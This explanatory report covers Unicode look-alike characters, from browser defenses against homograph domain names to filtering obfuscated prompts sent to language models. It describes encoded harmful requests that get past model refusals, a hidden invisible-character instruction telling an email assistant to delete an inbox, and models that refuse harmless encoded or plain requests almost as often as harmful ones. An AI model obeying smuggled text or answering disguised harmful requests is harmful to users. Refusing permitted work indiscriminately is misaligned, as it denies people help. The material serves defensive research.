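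Scoring decoding too strictly causes a related error. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* at first required a nearly exact copy, so one wrong word counted as a failure to decode. A more sensible rule changed 328 results from "could not decode" to "decoded". The strict rule would have excluded some requests from the analysis even though a model had understood them.

### Larger models

All four models in the main experiment are small, and look-alike letters were the only encoding that passed the checks on all of them. The researchers also chose their encodings and set their thresholds using the same 200 requests they report results for. The experiment shows that a harm gap can vanish while refusal stays high, but it doesn't show how often this happens in the models most people use.

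Nobody seems to have published a harm gap on encoded text for a leading commercial model. The largest model with a measured refusal rate on harmless encoded text appears to be gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Handa and colleagues (2025), as summarized in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, rewrote harmful requests to be safe but kept the alarming vocabulary, then encoded them with five ciphers. With one cipher, their test counted 40% of these requests as wrongly flagged as unsafe. Without the rate for the same requests in plain text, it is unclear how much of that the cipher caused.

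*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) provides a baseline for current models on plain text. It reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and others refuse 3% to 10% of the harmless JailbreakBench requests, much like the small models. It also counts refusals by the model separately from blocks by the filter in front of it. On a harder set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. A test of a commercial system with encoded requests would also need to count the two separately, because the filter may react to an encoding that the model handles well.

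Large models can also refuse indiscriminately in plain English. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 mostly leading models on requests for help with protein design that differed only in the protein. Some were ordinary human proteins, while others were toxins or came from dangerous organisms. Kimi K2.6 refused 95.3% of the requests in the most dangerous group but also 91.5% of the harmless ones, a difference of about 4 percentage points. Grok 4.20 ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate but had the largest difference, 79 points. The requests about dangerous organisms were framed as legitimate research, so it is debatable how many a model should refuse. Still, ranking the models by refusal rate would lead a buyer to a different choice than ranking them by this difference, as it did with look-alike letters.

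Some direct evidence shows that encodings trigger false alarms in commercial systems, but it doesn't include rates. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* warns that Base64 strings, hexadecimal and the identifiers programmers use for versions of their code can set off its filters against help with weapons of mass destruction. It advises users to explain in the surrounding text why the string is there. The filter that paused Sweigart's harmless ROT13 message on Claude Opus 4.6 may have reacted in a similar way.

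### Whether blanket refusal is good enough

A developer might reply that none of this matters much, because few honest people write to a chatbot in Cyrillic look-alikes, and those who do can retype the message. If disguise is a sign of bad intent, refusing all disguised text has little downside and prevents some harm. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* takes no position on this, because it addresses what the refusal rate measures, not what a model should do.

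The reply is reasonable for some kinds of text but much weaker for obfuscated text in general. An English sentence in which most of the letters are Cyrillic rarely has an innocent purpose, and a developer can reject such text with a simple rule. But programmers routinely paste in error logs, configuration files and Base64 strings, as Maddula points out. Bin Safi notes that Arabic and Hindi speakers often write their languages in Latin letters online. A blanket refusal would give them worse service when they use their everyday spelling. Even mixed Latin and Cyrillic can be innocent, as in the scanned Uzbek documents that Ochilov and colleagues corrected.

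Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the safety checks on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 also cover files and web search results, so text the user never typed can cause a block. Retyping the message would not help in that case. Anthropic calls these checks "intentionally broad", but it usually passes a blocked request to a less capable model, which makes false alarms easier to justify because the user still gets an answer.

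The bigger problem is that the models' blanket refusal is an unreliable safeguard. Llama's refusals depended largely on a sentence announcing the encoding, which someone with bad intentions could leave out. The blanket refusal also didn't cover every disguise. Llama answered 41% of the harmful requests in bold letters, and Tülu answered 56%. If a developer decides that some form of text is not worth accepting, an explicit rule would reject it consistently, and users could find out what the rule is.

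## How browsers handle look-alike domain names

Web browsers have applied explicit rules to look-alike characters in domain names since 2005. People rely on the name in the address bar to know which site they are on, so someone who trusts a look-alike may type a password into a fraudulent site. Software can easily tell a look-alike from the real name by its code points, but it also has to work out which differences a person would miss.

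### From microsoft.com to apple.com

Domain names could originally contain only the letters a to z, digits and hyphens. Internationalized domain names, standardized in 2003, can also contain characters such as ö or Cyrillic letters. They made it practical to carry out homograph attacks, in which someone registers a name that looks like another but consists of different characters.

Evgeniy Gabrilovich and Alex Gontmakher, two researchers at the Technion in Israel, had already anticipated this. They registered a version of microsoft.com with a Cyrillic c and o, according to *IDN homograph attack*, a guide on Punycoder, a website about encoded domain names. Their paper appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in February 2002.

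In February 2005, Eric Johanson showed at the hacker conference ShmooCon that the attack worked in ordinary browsers. Firefox, Safari and Opera displayed an imitation of paypal.com with a Cyrillic а as if it were the real name. Internet Explorer was safe only because it could not display internationalized names. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, responded with a list of top-level domains (endings such as .com or .jp) whose operators, called registries, had rules against look-alikes. Firefox showed internationalized names in an encoded form under any other ending.

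Browsers later added rules against mixing scripts within a name, which would have caught the PayPal imitation. In *Phishing with Unicode Domains*, Xudong Zheng (2017) described registering аррӏе.com, which didn't break these rules because all five letters before the dot are Cyrillic. Chrome, Firefox and Opera displayed a name indistinguishable by eye from apple.com. Zheng's site also had a valid security certificate, so the address bar showed a padlock. A basic certificate of this kind shows only that the site's owner controls the domain, not that the domain belongs to the company it resembles.

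### Punycode

For compatibility with older systems, browsers convert internationalized domain names to ASCII, the set of 128 basic characters, before looking them up. They convert each label (a part of the name between dots) separately. The ASCII spelling is called Punycode and begins with "xn--". *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome*, a page from the documentation of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, gives the example of http://öbb.at, which becomes `http://xn--bb-eka.at`.

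In that name, "bb" is what remains of the label without the ö, and "eka" encodes which character is missing and where it goes. The letters "eka" stand for the number 354. To decode it, software counts through the ways of inserting a non-ASCII character into "bb", starting with code point 128 in each of the three possible positions, then 129 in each, and so on. Since ö has code point 246, which is 118 more than 128, 118 × 3 = 354 insertions come before ö in the first position.

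Converting a domain name between Unicode and Punycode loses no information, so a browser can display either form. The Unicode form is readable but may hide an imitation that the Punycode, though unreadable, would expose. If only the first letter of "apple" is Cyrillic, the Punycode is `xn--pple-43d.com`, and Zheng's all-Cyrillic name becomes `xn--80ak6aa92e.com`. A browser's display policy is the set of rules it uses to choose between the two forms.

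### Comparing skeletons

One way to find deceptive names is to compare their skeletons. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Davis and Suignard, 2025), version 17.0 of Unicode Technical Standard 39, sets out the procedure. It uses a data file that assigns many characters a prototype, a standard character or sequence that looks the same or similar. For example, the Cyrillic а has the Latin a as its prototype, the digit 1 has a small Latin l, and œ has the two letters "oe". A character with no entry is its own prototype.

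The procedure has four steps:

1. Split accented letters into a plain letter and a separate accent, using a form of Unicode normalization called NFD.
2. Remove characters that are normally invisible.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
4. Apply NFD again, since the prototypes may have brought in new accents.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are identical. The table compares the word "capital" with a version that has a Cyrillic а as its second letter, an invisible character after the p, and the digit 1 at the end.

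| Stage | Plain word | Altered word |
|---|---|---|
| Original | c a p i t a l | c а p (invisible) i t a 1 |
| After step 1 | c a p i t a l | c а p (invisible) i t a 1 |
| After step 2 | c a p i t a l | c а p i t a 1 |
| After step 3 | c a p i t a l | c a p i t a l |
| After step 4 | c a p i t a l | c a p i t a l |

If the text contains a right-to-left script, such as Hebrew or Arabic, the software arranges the characters in the order they appear on screen, from left to right, before the four steps. It does this because two strings can look alike on screen even if the computer stores their characters in different orders.

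The skeleton is only for comparing strings. In the data file, the prototype of m is "rn", because the two can look alike in small type. The skeletons of "modem" and "modern" are therefore both "rnodern". The match is correct, since a reader might confuse the words, but replacing a text with its skeleton would misspell ordinary words and merge different ones. Davis and Suignard warn that the result can look like "a hodgepodge of different scripts" and that software should not use it to normalize names. Prototypes can also change between versions of Unicode, so a program that stores skeletons has to recalculate them after every update.

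The procedure gives a yes-or-no answer, although similarity between characters is a matter of degree and depends on the font and the reader. It also assumes that if A looks like B and B looks like C, then A looks like C. For example, the standard treats the Turkish dotless ı as equivalent to i because the two look the same with an accent, although most readers can tell them apart without one. Davis and Suignard accept some such false matches because measuring the similarity of every pair would take far more computation and better data.

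The procedure misses other look-alikes. It replaces one character at a time, so it doesn't match two spellings of the Tamil word *shri* that start with different letters but look identical on some common platforms. It also keeps accents, so "capitál" and "capital" have different skeletons even though a hurried reader might not notice the difference.

### Working out which scripts a name uses

If browsers blocked every name that looks like another, they would also block the genuine paypal.com, because it looks like its imitations. Browsers therefore also check which scripts a name contains.

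Software first looks up the scripts in which each character can occur. Most letters occur in only one, such as Latin or Cyrillic. Digits and hyphens occur in every script, so they never rule one out. The software then keeps only the scripts that all the characters share, which Davis and Suignard call the resolved script set. If no script is left, the string mixes scripts.

A rule this simple would reject ordinary Japanese. The word for "eraser", 消しゴム, combines Chinese characters with hiragana and katakana, the two Japanese syllabaries, and Unicode classifies these as three scripts. The standard solves this by adding "Japanese" to each character's set of scripts. It does the same for Korean, and for Chinese written with its phonetic symbols.

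| String | Scripts of its characters | Resolved script set |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | Latin | Latin |
| Circ1e | Latin, and a digit | Latin |
| СігсӀе | Cyrillic | Cyrillic |
| Сirсlе | Latin and Cyrillic | empty |
| 消しゴム | Chinese characters, hiragana, katakana | Japanese |
| Tシャツ | Latin and katakana | empty |

The last string is the ordinary Japanese word for "T-shirt". It still counts as mixed, so a policy that accepts such words needs a further exception for Latin letters. The standard provides one in its restriction levels. Each level allows everything that the levels above it in the table allow, and something more.

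| Restriction level | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASCII-Only | Basic characters | circle |
| Single Script | Any string with a shared script | bücher |
| Highly Restrictive | Latin with Japanese, Korean or Chinese | Tシャツ |
| Moderately Restrictive | Latin with one other widely used script, except Cyrillic and Greek | gօօgle with an Armenian օ |
| Minimally Restrictive | Any mixture of scripts | Toys-Я-Us |
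| Unrestricted | Characters unsuitable for names, such as symbols | I♥NY |

Every character in Zheng's аррӏе is Cyrillic. The fourth letter, which looks like an l, is the palochka, used in several languages of the Caucasus, and the other letters are common in Russian. The resolved script set is therefore Cyrillic, which puts the name at the Single Script level, and a rule against mixing scripts does not block it. The Latin ending .com does not change this, because browsers check each label separately.

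Davis and Suignard combine skeletons and script sets to sort confusable pairs into classes:

- **Single-script confusables** have at least one script in common. "Modem" and "modern" are both Latin.
- **Mixed-script confusables** have none in common. An example is "paypal" and "pаypаl", where the second string has two Cyrillic letters and so an empty script set.
- **Whole-script confusables** are mixed-script confusables in which neither string mixes scripts by itself, such as the Latin "scope" and the Cyrillic "ѕсоре".

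A rule against mixing can catch the imitation of "paypal", but not the imitation of "scope" or the similarity between "modem" and "modern".

### Chrome's checks

Chrome converts each label to Unicode and then runs a series of checks. According to Chromium's documentation, it displays the label in Punycode if any of the following is true, in this order:

1. The conversion produces an error, for instance because the label begins with a combining accent.
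2. The label contains a character that Unicode Technical Standard 39 does not allow in names.
3. It contains a character on Chrome's own list of disallowed characters.
4. It mixes scripts in a way that the Highly Restrictive level does not allow, or combines accented Latin letters with another script.
5. It mixes number systems, such as European and Bengali digits.
6. It contains something invisible, such as the same accent twice on one letter.
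7. It uses a character in an unusual place, such as a raised dot outside the Catalan combination l·l.
8. It is a mixed-script confusable.
9. It consists entirely of letters from another script that look like Latin ones, and the top-level domain is not one where such names are normal.
10. It contains only digits and characters that look like digits.
11. It matches a pattern that Chrome's developers consider dangerous.
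12. After Chrome removes the accents, its skeleton is the same as that of a well-known domain.

Otherwise Chrome displays the label in Unicode. An imitation of ebay.com with one Cyrillic а fails the fourth check, and Zheng's imitation of apple.com fails the ninth. The name googlé.com passes every check before the last because é is an ordinary Latin letter.

The ninth check exists because Zheng reported the problem to Google and Mozilla in January 2017. Google fixed Chrome's code in March and released the change in Chrome 58. A year earlier, the company had considered a general check for whole-script confusables but decided against it. Google engineer Jungshik Shin explained in *Implement a new IDN display policy* that the check would block common labels such as the German word "bücher", the Swedish "färgbolaget", and рф, the Cyrillic top-level domain for Russia. Many legitimate words have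 a look-alike spelling in another script, and a check that considers only the label cannot tell the original from the imitation.

Chrome uses the top-level domain as a clue. A Cyrillic label that looks Latin is suspicious under .com but normal under .рф, or under .ru and .ua, where many Cyrillic names exist. This works because the domain name itself includes some evidence of its context. The clue is only a rough guide, because a Russian company may want a Cyrillic name under .com, and some ordinary Russian words consist only of letters that look Latin.

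The fourth check became stricter in October 2017. Until then Chrome had used the Moderately Restrictive level, with special rules for troublesome combinations of scripts. For example, *Block Tifinagh + Latin mix* (jungshik, 2017) banned every combination of Latin with Tifinagh, a script for Berber languages, because one Tifinagh letter resembles a small l. None of the roughly one million internationalized names under .com at the time mixed the two scripts. A reviewer asked whether Chrome should block other combinations in advance, and the reply was that a new comparison with well-known domains had made this much less necessary.

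*Change the script mixing policy to highly restrictive* (Shin, 2017) replaced several of these special rules with the stricter level. The registries of .com, .net and .org already refused names that combined Latin with another script, except Chinese, Japanese or Korean, so Shin argued that the change would have no practical effect there but would protect users under top-level domains with looser rules.

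Of the checks in the list, only the comparison with well-known domains tests a name against the sites an attacker might be imitating. It can catch look-alikes that use accented letters, which are too common to ban. It also has the clearest limit, because it protects only the domains it includes. In the dissertation *Robustifying Machine Learning based Security Applications*, Jan (2020) counted 5,001 domains in Chrome's code and found that Chrome had added 31 pairs of look-alikes to those in Unicode's data file.

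Chrome can also show a full-page warning instead of the site. To decide whether to show it, Chrome compares the skeleton of the address with those of the 500 most popular domains and of sites the user has recently engaged with. It can therefore detect an imitation of a small local bank's site if the user regularly visits the real one. The warning does not appear for sites the user visits often, and users can click past it. Chrome makes all these comparisons on the user's device.

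### Firefox and Safari

Mozilla saw the same problem but drew a different conclusion about who should solve it. By about 2013, more than a thousand new top-level domains were on the way, and Mozilla could not keep its list of trusted registries up to date. Mozilla's *Security/Reviews/IDN* explains the replacement, a rule against mixing scripts. Mozilla wanted to treat all languages equally and to make a name look the same in every copy of Firefox. Otherwise, a business would not know how many of its customers saw "gobbledigook" instead of its name.

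In the review, Mozilla knowingly accepted whole-script confusables, such as "caxap" in Latin letters and "сахар", the Russian word for sugar. It did so because there had been no reports of trouble with such names in other browsers, many registrars already refused to sell two look-alike names to different owners, and a browser had no workable way to detect the problem in the milliseconds before it displayed a page. If attacks occurred, Mozilla planned to blame the registries.

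Zheng's demonstration weakened the first of these reasons and Chrome's new check weakened the last, but Mozilla kept its position in 2017. It told owners of .com names to look for whole-script imitations and register any they found. In March 2018, Krebs on Security (2018) reported on an all-Cyrillic imitation of ca.com. Chrome, Safari, Edge and Internet Explorer showed it in Punycode, while Firefox showed the look-alike name.

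Firefox later adopted one of Chrome's rules, along with its test cases. In 2022, matt.bugbounty reported in *Adopt chromium idn_spoof_checker rules* that Firefox displayed the Japanese character ー next to Latin letters, where it looks like a hyphen. A Mozilla developer said the danger was mainly to names that already contain a hyphen, such as coca-cola.com. Chrome accepted the character only beside Japanese text, which the developer called "a clever compromise". Mozilla imported Chrome's test cases, disabled the ones that Firefox failed, and corrected the rule for this character in Firefox 110. According to Punycoder's guide, updated in September 2026, Firefox also checks for confusable letters and digits, and some of its checks depend on the top-level domain.

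Apple took the simplest approach to Cyrillic in Safari. It left Cyrillic, Greek and Cherokee off the browser's list of acceptable scripts because they resemble Latin. This stopped Zheng's imitation of apple.com, but it also made every legitimate Russian or Greek name unreadable. In its review, Mozilla called the ban "rather culturally imperialistic". More recent versions of Safari's code make exceptions for particular top-level domains, according to Punycoder.

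### Registries and password managers

A registry can prevent an attack by refusing to register a look-alike name, while a browser can only make the attack visible. The registry knows which names already exist, can take its time to decide, and can limit the characters it accepts. *ShamFinder* (2019), a study of automatic homograph detection, notes that nobody can register "ácm.jp" to imitate acm.jp, because the Japanese registry does not accept accented Latin letters.

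ICANN, which coordinates domain names, published its first guidelines on internationalized names with several registries in 2003. Version 4.1 took effect in April 2025 for registries that run generic domains such as .com under contract with ICANN. The guidelines restrict script mixing and cover how to handle variants, which are names that count as equivalent. Once someone registers a name, for example, a registry can stop anyone else from registering its look-alike. UASG (2017), a group that promotes the acceptance of internationalized names, notes that the restrictions on mixing exempt languages that need several scripts, such as Japanese.

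But registry rules have gaps. A restriction on mixing scripts still permits whole-script confusables, and Zheng bought one under .com. Registries also don't control the labels a domain's owner adds in front of it. Mozilla's review gives the example of blogspot.com, where each blog had its own name that no registry had approved.

A password manager stores each password with the domain name it belongs to and offers to fill it in only on exactly that domain. The imitation of apple.com has different code points, so the password manager does not offer the password there, however convincing the name looks to the user. This method needs no table of look-alikes and works equally well against "paypa1.com". Zheng recommended password managers for this reason.

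The comparison works because the password manager has already stored the correct name. It cannot help someone who has never visited the real site, or stop a user who assumes the missing suggestion is a malfunction and types the password by hand.

### What still gets through

The most detailed measurements come from *Assessing Browser-level Defense against IDN-based Phishing* (Hu, Jan and colleagues, 2021), which tested browser versions released between January 2015 and April 2020. The researchers created 9,119 domain names, loaded them in each browser, recorded the screen and used text recognition to see whether the address bar showed Unicode or Punycode. They found weaknesses in every browser they tested. Jan's dissertation describes the project in more detail.

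Punycoder's guide also gives the study's results for 1,855 look-alike names that people had registered. The table shows how often each browser displayed the potentially deceptive Unicode form.

| Browser in spring 2020 | Constructed names (%) | Registered look-alikes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 19.9 | 35.9 |
| Safari | 41.8 | 90.3 |
| Firefox | 43.5 | 93.9 |

The researchers made many of the constructed names to test whether a browser followed its stated rules, and most of those would not fool anyone, so the figures for constructed names do not measure how often an attack would succeed. The figures for registered look-alikes are more relevant. Safari did badly on them even though it blocked Cyrillic and Greek, which suggests that most of these look-alikes used accented Latin letters.

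All the browsers blocked every name that mixed Latin, Cyrillic and Greek, so the rule that would have stopped the 2005 imitation of PayPal was working. But Chrome displayed 85.3% of the Cyrillic whole-script confusables in Unicode, although it had introduced a check against them three years earlier. Jan found that Chrome accepted them under common endings such as .com and .net. Hu and colleagues also report that Chrome had reversed some rules and allowed certain look-alikes again. According to Punycoder, Chrome's developers did this to avoid disrupting legitimate names. According to Chromium's current documentation, Chrome shows whole-script confusables in Punycode under .com, so the 85.3% figure is not a reliable guide to how Chrome behaves today.

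The comparison with well-known domains was more reliable but still missed some imitations. The researchers built names to trigger this check, using the same look-alikes that Chrome relied on, and Chrome missed 13.3% of them. It also missed 40% of imitations of .gov, .mil and .edu sites. Many of the real sites were not popular enough to be on its list of well-known domains.

People disagree about whether that second gap matters. A member of the research team, under the username wanggang1107, reported similar names to Mozilla in *IDN homograph spoofing by mixing latin with accented latin extended glyphs*. A Mozilla developer replied that comparison with popular domains was the best practical solution, and that the names it missed would be worth almost nothing to an attacker as long as they did not imitate banks or other widely used sites. Jan disagrees and considers government, military and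 university sites valuable targets despite their modest traffic. Jan's argument seems stronger for targeted attacks, in which the attacker needs to fool only the staff of one institution.

The researchers also tested whether people notice look-alikes. They showed participants screenshots of real websites with either the real domain name or an imitation in the address bar, and asked whether the name was, for example, bankofamerica.com. Across 6,510 answers, participants were right about 94.6% of the real names, but only 48.5% of the imitations that browsers block and 55.2% of those that get through. The imitations that get through were slightly easier to spot, but they still fooled or confused people almost half the time. People who are not looking for a fake would probably do worse, because the question drew participants' attention to the address bar.

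It is less clear how often criminals use such names. The internet industry association eco calls this kind of phishing rare. Punycoder cites a 2022 study by the internet company Akamai, which found 6,670 active look-alike domains in 32 days of traffic and 29,071 devices that had contacted at least one. That is a small number for the internet as a whole, and contacting a domain does not mean anyone lost a password. Attackers also have simpler options. *Improving Homograph Attack Classification* (2020) points out that changing "blogspot.com" to "bl0gspot.com" requires no special characters. The Punycode form of that name is identical to the name itself.

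### The cost to legitimate names

Before introducing their 2016 policy, Chrome's developers estimated that it would display about 0.2% of the roughly one million internationalized names under .com in Punycode. Nearly all of the affected names, about 2,050, contained characters outside the permitted set. The policy would also affect 48 of 200,000 names under .xyz, 3 of 25,000 under .jp, and none of the roughly 860,000 under .рф.

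These rates are low, but they measure how many names the policy would change, not how many of those were harmless. They also predate the checks for whole-script confusables and well-known domains. Chrome's full-page warning can affect honest owners too. If a company registers both example.com and éxample.com to protect itself, Chrome may block the second. Chromium advises such owners to redirect the extra name to the main one, which Chrome treats as a sign that the two belong together.

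A stricter policy would do the most harm by blocking accented letters. The letter ı in "tumbı", one of the names the researchers reported to Mozilla, looks like a damaged i to an English speaker but is a separate letter in Turkish. A Mozilla developer refused to block such letters because "it's the World Wide Web, not the English Web". Developers also cannot treat their use as mixing scripts, since ä, è and ı all belong to the Latin script.

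Punycode protects users only if they notice it and understand what it means, and there is reason to doubt both. *Improving Homograph Attack Classification* argues that people who have clicked a link usually look at the page rather than the address bar. The user study by Hu and colleagues did not test whether users notice or understand Punycode, because it showed the look-alike names in Unicode.

Even an attentive user may learn little from Punycode. The "xn--" prefix is a clear warning to someone expecting apple.com, but someone who regularly visits öbb.at would have to remember that `xn--bb-eka.at` is correct and that `xn--bb-bka.at`, the Punycode for õbb.at, is not. The Mozilla developer who replied to the researchers noted that Punycode names tend to look alike and mean nothing to people who could have read the original script. For those people, showing Punycode can make imitation easier.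 Chrome's full-page warning is more useful to them because it names the site they may have meant to visit.

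## Applying domain-name rules to a model's input

A developer who wants to protect a language model from look-alike characters could borrow the rules that browsers use for domain names. How well these rules work depends on how closely a prompt resembles a domain name.

### Who misreads the text

In a homograph attack, the browser correctly opens the site named in the address bar, but the user misreads the name as that of a different site.

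The person who types an obfuscated prompt usually knows what it means, and the model often interprets it correctly. The safeguard misses the meaning, sometimes because it matches characters too exactly. A filter that searches for "capital" misses "cаpital" with a Cyrillic а, just as a password manager refuses to fill in a password on an imitation site. A safeguard has to recognize when two different strings mean the same thing, whereas a browser has to keep people from mistaking one string for another.

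Domain names are also much easier to check than prompts. A label has at most 63 characters from a restricted set, and a browser can compare it with the names of well-known sites. A prompt can be many pages long and contain any Unicode character, and there is no list of genuine prompts to compare it with. If a registry rejects a name, the applicant can pick another, but someone asking about a Russian word has to use Russian letters.

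Computer programs fall somewhere in between. They are long and often mix scripts, but the names of their variables and functions form a finite list. The Unicode Consortium's separate standard for source code changes several of the rules for domain names, which suggests how those rules might work on longer text.

### Replacing text with its skeleton

Running every prompt through the skeleton procedure, which replaces look-alikes with standard characters, would damage ordinary text. For example, the Russian word "сор" means litter. Unicode's data file maps its three letters to the Latin c, o and p, so its skeleton is the English word "cop". A model that received the skeleton would answer a question about litter as if it were about the police.

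The procedure would garble English too, turning "Room 111" into "Roorn lll". It also deletes invisible characters, some of which affect meaning. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of the Persian word for "update", به‌روز, which contains an invisible character that keeps two letters from joining. Without it, the word becomes the name Behrooz.

A safeguard could instead use skeletons for their intended purpose, comparing strings. It would compute the skeleton of each word in the prompt and each word on a filter's list, look for matches, and pass the original text to the model. This would find "cаpital". But if "cop" were on the list, it would also match the Russian word "сор", so the filter would need to take the language into account. It would also miss the many harmful requests that contain no listed word.

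Another option is a smaller map that replaces only look-alikes from other scripts and leaves ordinary Latin letters and digits alone. Adjei and Ayivor (2025), in *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency*, tested how much detectors of fraudulent business email depend on such a map. They combined about 4,000 legitimate emails with about 4,000 fraudulent ones written by a language model, then added look-alikes and invisible characters to 30% of the fraudulent ones. One detector, CatBoost, used 35 features such as average word length and the number of words expressing urgency. Another used the frequencies of words and short phrases. The table shows recall, the percentage of altered fraudulent messages that each detector caught.

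| Detector | No map | Small map | Full map |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 50.72 | 73.91 | 93.12 |
| Word frequencies | 98.55 | 98.91 | 98.91 |

CatBoost missed about half of the altered messages without a map and 7% with the full map. The word-based detector's results hardly changed. The percentages fit a sample of 276 altered messages, which would mean the full map helped the word-based detector catch just one more. The study elsewhere gives CatBoost's recall on altered messages as 97.31%, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop in recall without a map is far larger than that discrepancy.

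CatBoost's results show that a safeguard can depend heavily on a map. The word-based detector's steady results are weak evidence that a safety filter could work without one. Adjei and Ayivor suggest that changing single characters affects word-based features less, which is surprising because one changed letter turns a familiar word into an unknown one. The detector may have had enough unaltered words, and the task may have been easy. Many of the legitimate emails came from the energy company Enron in 2001 and 2002, and a modern language model wrote the fraudulent ones, so the two groups probably differed in vocabulary and style. The word-based detector separated them almost perfectly on the full test set.

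No map of look-alike characters is complete, and the gaps matter more for prompts than for domain names. The Unicode Consortium notes that its collection, which concentrates on characters suitable for names, does not thoroughly cover all of Unicode. The gaps do little harm in Chrome because it rejects most characters unsuitable for names before it checks for look-alikes, but a chatbot that accepts any character lacks that protection.

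A map also has to suit the errors in the text it is applied to. In the study of scanned Uzbek documents, Ochilov and colleagues also tested a rule-based corrector, which restored 99.3% of the look-alikes in artificial test data but only 7.2% of those in real scans. The correct letter was sometimes Cyrillic. In one example, the scanned text had "ep" in Latin letters where the correct version was the Cyrillic "ер". A map that always converts to Latin would have left this error in place and introduced it wherever the word was already correct.

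### Mixed scripts in ordinary writing

Chrome's rule against mixing scripts would reject many innocent prompts if it applied to whole messages. "What does сор mean in English?" mixes Latin and Cyrillic, as does almost any request to translate between English and Russian. A physics question may contain Δt, which combines a Greek letter with a Latin one. Russian programmers use names such as HTTPЗапрос ("HTTP request"), and bilingual people switch between languages in conversation.

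Even a single word can mix scripts by accident. *Mixed-script detection in identifier chunks* (Leroy, 2022) describes a programmer who changes the Russian "строки" ("strings") to "строка" ("string") but has the keyboard set to Latin. The word looks right, but its last letter is now a Latin "a", and the program won't compile.

Uzbekistan is still changing from Cyrillic to Latin, and its official documents often use both alphabets on one page. Ochilov and colleagues classified 359 look-alike errors in scanned documents by hand and found them almost five times as dense on pages with both alphabets as on pages with one. In 327 cases, the error affected one or more letters within a word. A script check would flag most of these words as suspicious, though nobody had tried to disguise them. The researchers call mixed-script strings "perfectly ordinary" in such text and conclude that the conventional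 rules don't discriminate well enough there. Other people mix characters deliberately but harmlessly. Look-alikes are common on social media, where, as Di Cristofaro notes, the design of letters can be part of a person's or a brand's identity.

Checking each word separately avoids many of these false alarms. For source code, the Unicode Consortium advises against applying the mixing rule to whole names. Software should first split a name into chunks at punctuation and changes of capitalization, so that HTTPЗапрос becomes "HTTP" and "Запрос". It should then flag a chunk only if both of these conditions hold:

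1. The chunk mixes scripts in a way that the Highly Restrictive level does not allow.
2. A string that looks the same could be written entirely in one of the chunk's own scripts.

The second condition separates deceptive mixtures from obvious ones. A reader can see that Δt contains a Greek letter, because no Latin letter looks like Δ. The table compares this rule with a simpler one that flags any word that mixes Latin letters with letters from another alphabet.

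| Word | What it contains | Simple rule | Refined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| cаpital | Latin, with a Cyrillic а | flagged | flagged |
| строкa | Cyrillic, with a Latin a | flagged | flagged |
| HTTPЗапрос | A Latin part and a Cyrillic part | flagged | passed |
| Δt | Greek and Latin | flagged | passed |
| dρ | Latin and Greek | flagged | flagged |
| сор | Cyrillic only | passed | passed |

The refined rule catches the look-alike from the France question and accepts most of the ordinary mixtures. It still wrongly flags dρ, a normal expression in physics, because the Greek ρ resembles a p. Leroy acknowledges this and suggests that some users may need to switch the check off. The rule also cannot distinguish a disguised English word from a Russian typing error, so a flag justifies a closer look at the word but not refusing the request.

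A word written entirely in look-alikes from one script passes both rules. For source code, the main defence against such words is to compare all the names in a program with one another, as the Rust compiler does. Leroy considers this comparison more effective against deliberate attacks and thinks the check on mixed scripts mainly helps with accidents. The comparison can't be applied to a prompt, because a prompt has no such set of names.

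The rest of the sentence helps somewhat in judging an all-Cyrillic word, much as the top-level domain helps Chrome judge a Cyrillic label. Several all-Cyrillic words that look like English words are suspicious in an otherwise English paragraph. But a learner who asks what "сор" means also puts one all-Cyrillic word in an English sentence. Accidents can produce the same pattern. In 32 of the 359 Uzbek errors, a whole word had switched alphabet.

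### Marking unusual characters

Showing a domain name in Punycode alerts a person to a disguised name that would otherwise look normal. A similar warning does nothing to stop users who disguise their own requests, since they already know what they typed. It is more useful when a model reads text that someone else wrote, such as an email or a web page, because the user may then be the victim, as in a homograph attack.

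Invisible characters are the clearest example. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* describes an assistant that summarizes emails. An attacker could send an ordinary-looking message containing a hidden instruction to delete the inbox, written in invisible characters that correspond to basic letters and symbols. The user wouldn't see the instruction, but the model could read and follow it.

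Some tools already warn people about such characters. In 2021, the code-hosting site GitHub began marking files that contain characters that change the direction of text, which can make code run differently from how it appears (GitHub, *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text*, 2021). It later added a broader warning about hidden characters, explaining that text containing them may be interpreted differently from how it appears, "especially by AI" (GitHub, 2025).

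A warning about hidden characters does not help with visible look-alikes. Slashdot's *Curl Warns GitHub About 'Malicious Unicode' Security Issue* reports that a contributor to curl, a widely used data-transfer program, replaced an ordinary letter with a look-alike in a proposed change, and none of the project's reviewers or automated tests caught it. The project then added a check that scans all its files, which is practical because most of them contain only basic characters. Stenberg's *detecting malicious unicode* (2025) adds that GitHub said it was working on its own fix.

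Marking every look-alike works badly in more varied text. The Unicode Consortium warns that it causes so many false alarms in non-Latin scripts that people turn it off, even though writers of those scripts are the most likely to face real confusion. Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, had this problem. Its release notes, *February 2022 (version 1.65)* (2022), announced that the editor would no longer mark a look-alike in a non-Latin word if the word also had a letter that nobody could mistake for a basic Latin one. The editor would still mark "сор" under that rule, since all three letters look Latin.

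Complaints continued after the change. In *VSCode unicode characters highlight box*, Halonen (2024) advised fellow users of Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to turn the feature off because it put boxes around common symbols. Someone translating a computer game got the same advice in *Why some characters are marked out?*, a thread on the forum for the AI code editor Cursor. These are anecdotes, but they fit the Consortium's warning.

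Context makes it easier to tell whether an invisible character belongs. In *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) proposed that software display an invisible character as a missing glyph, usually an empty box, where it can serve no purpose, such as when the same invisible joiner appears twice in a row. They give attacks on AI systems as one reason. Their rule would not affect the Persian word for "update", because a single joining control between letters is not misplaced. It also would not affect the flags of England, Scotland and Wales, which consist of a black flag followed by invisible letters for the region.

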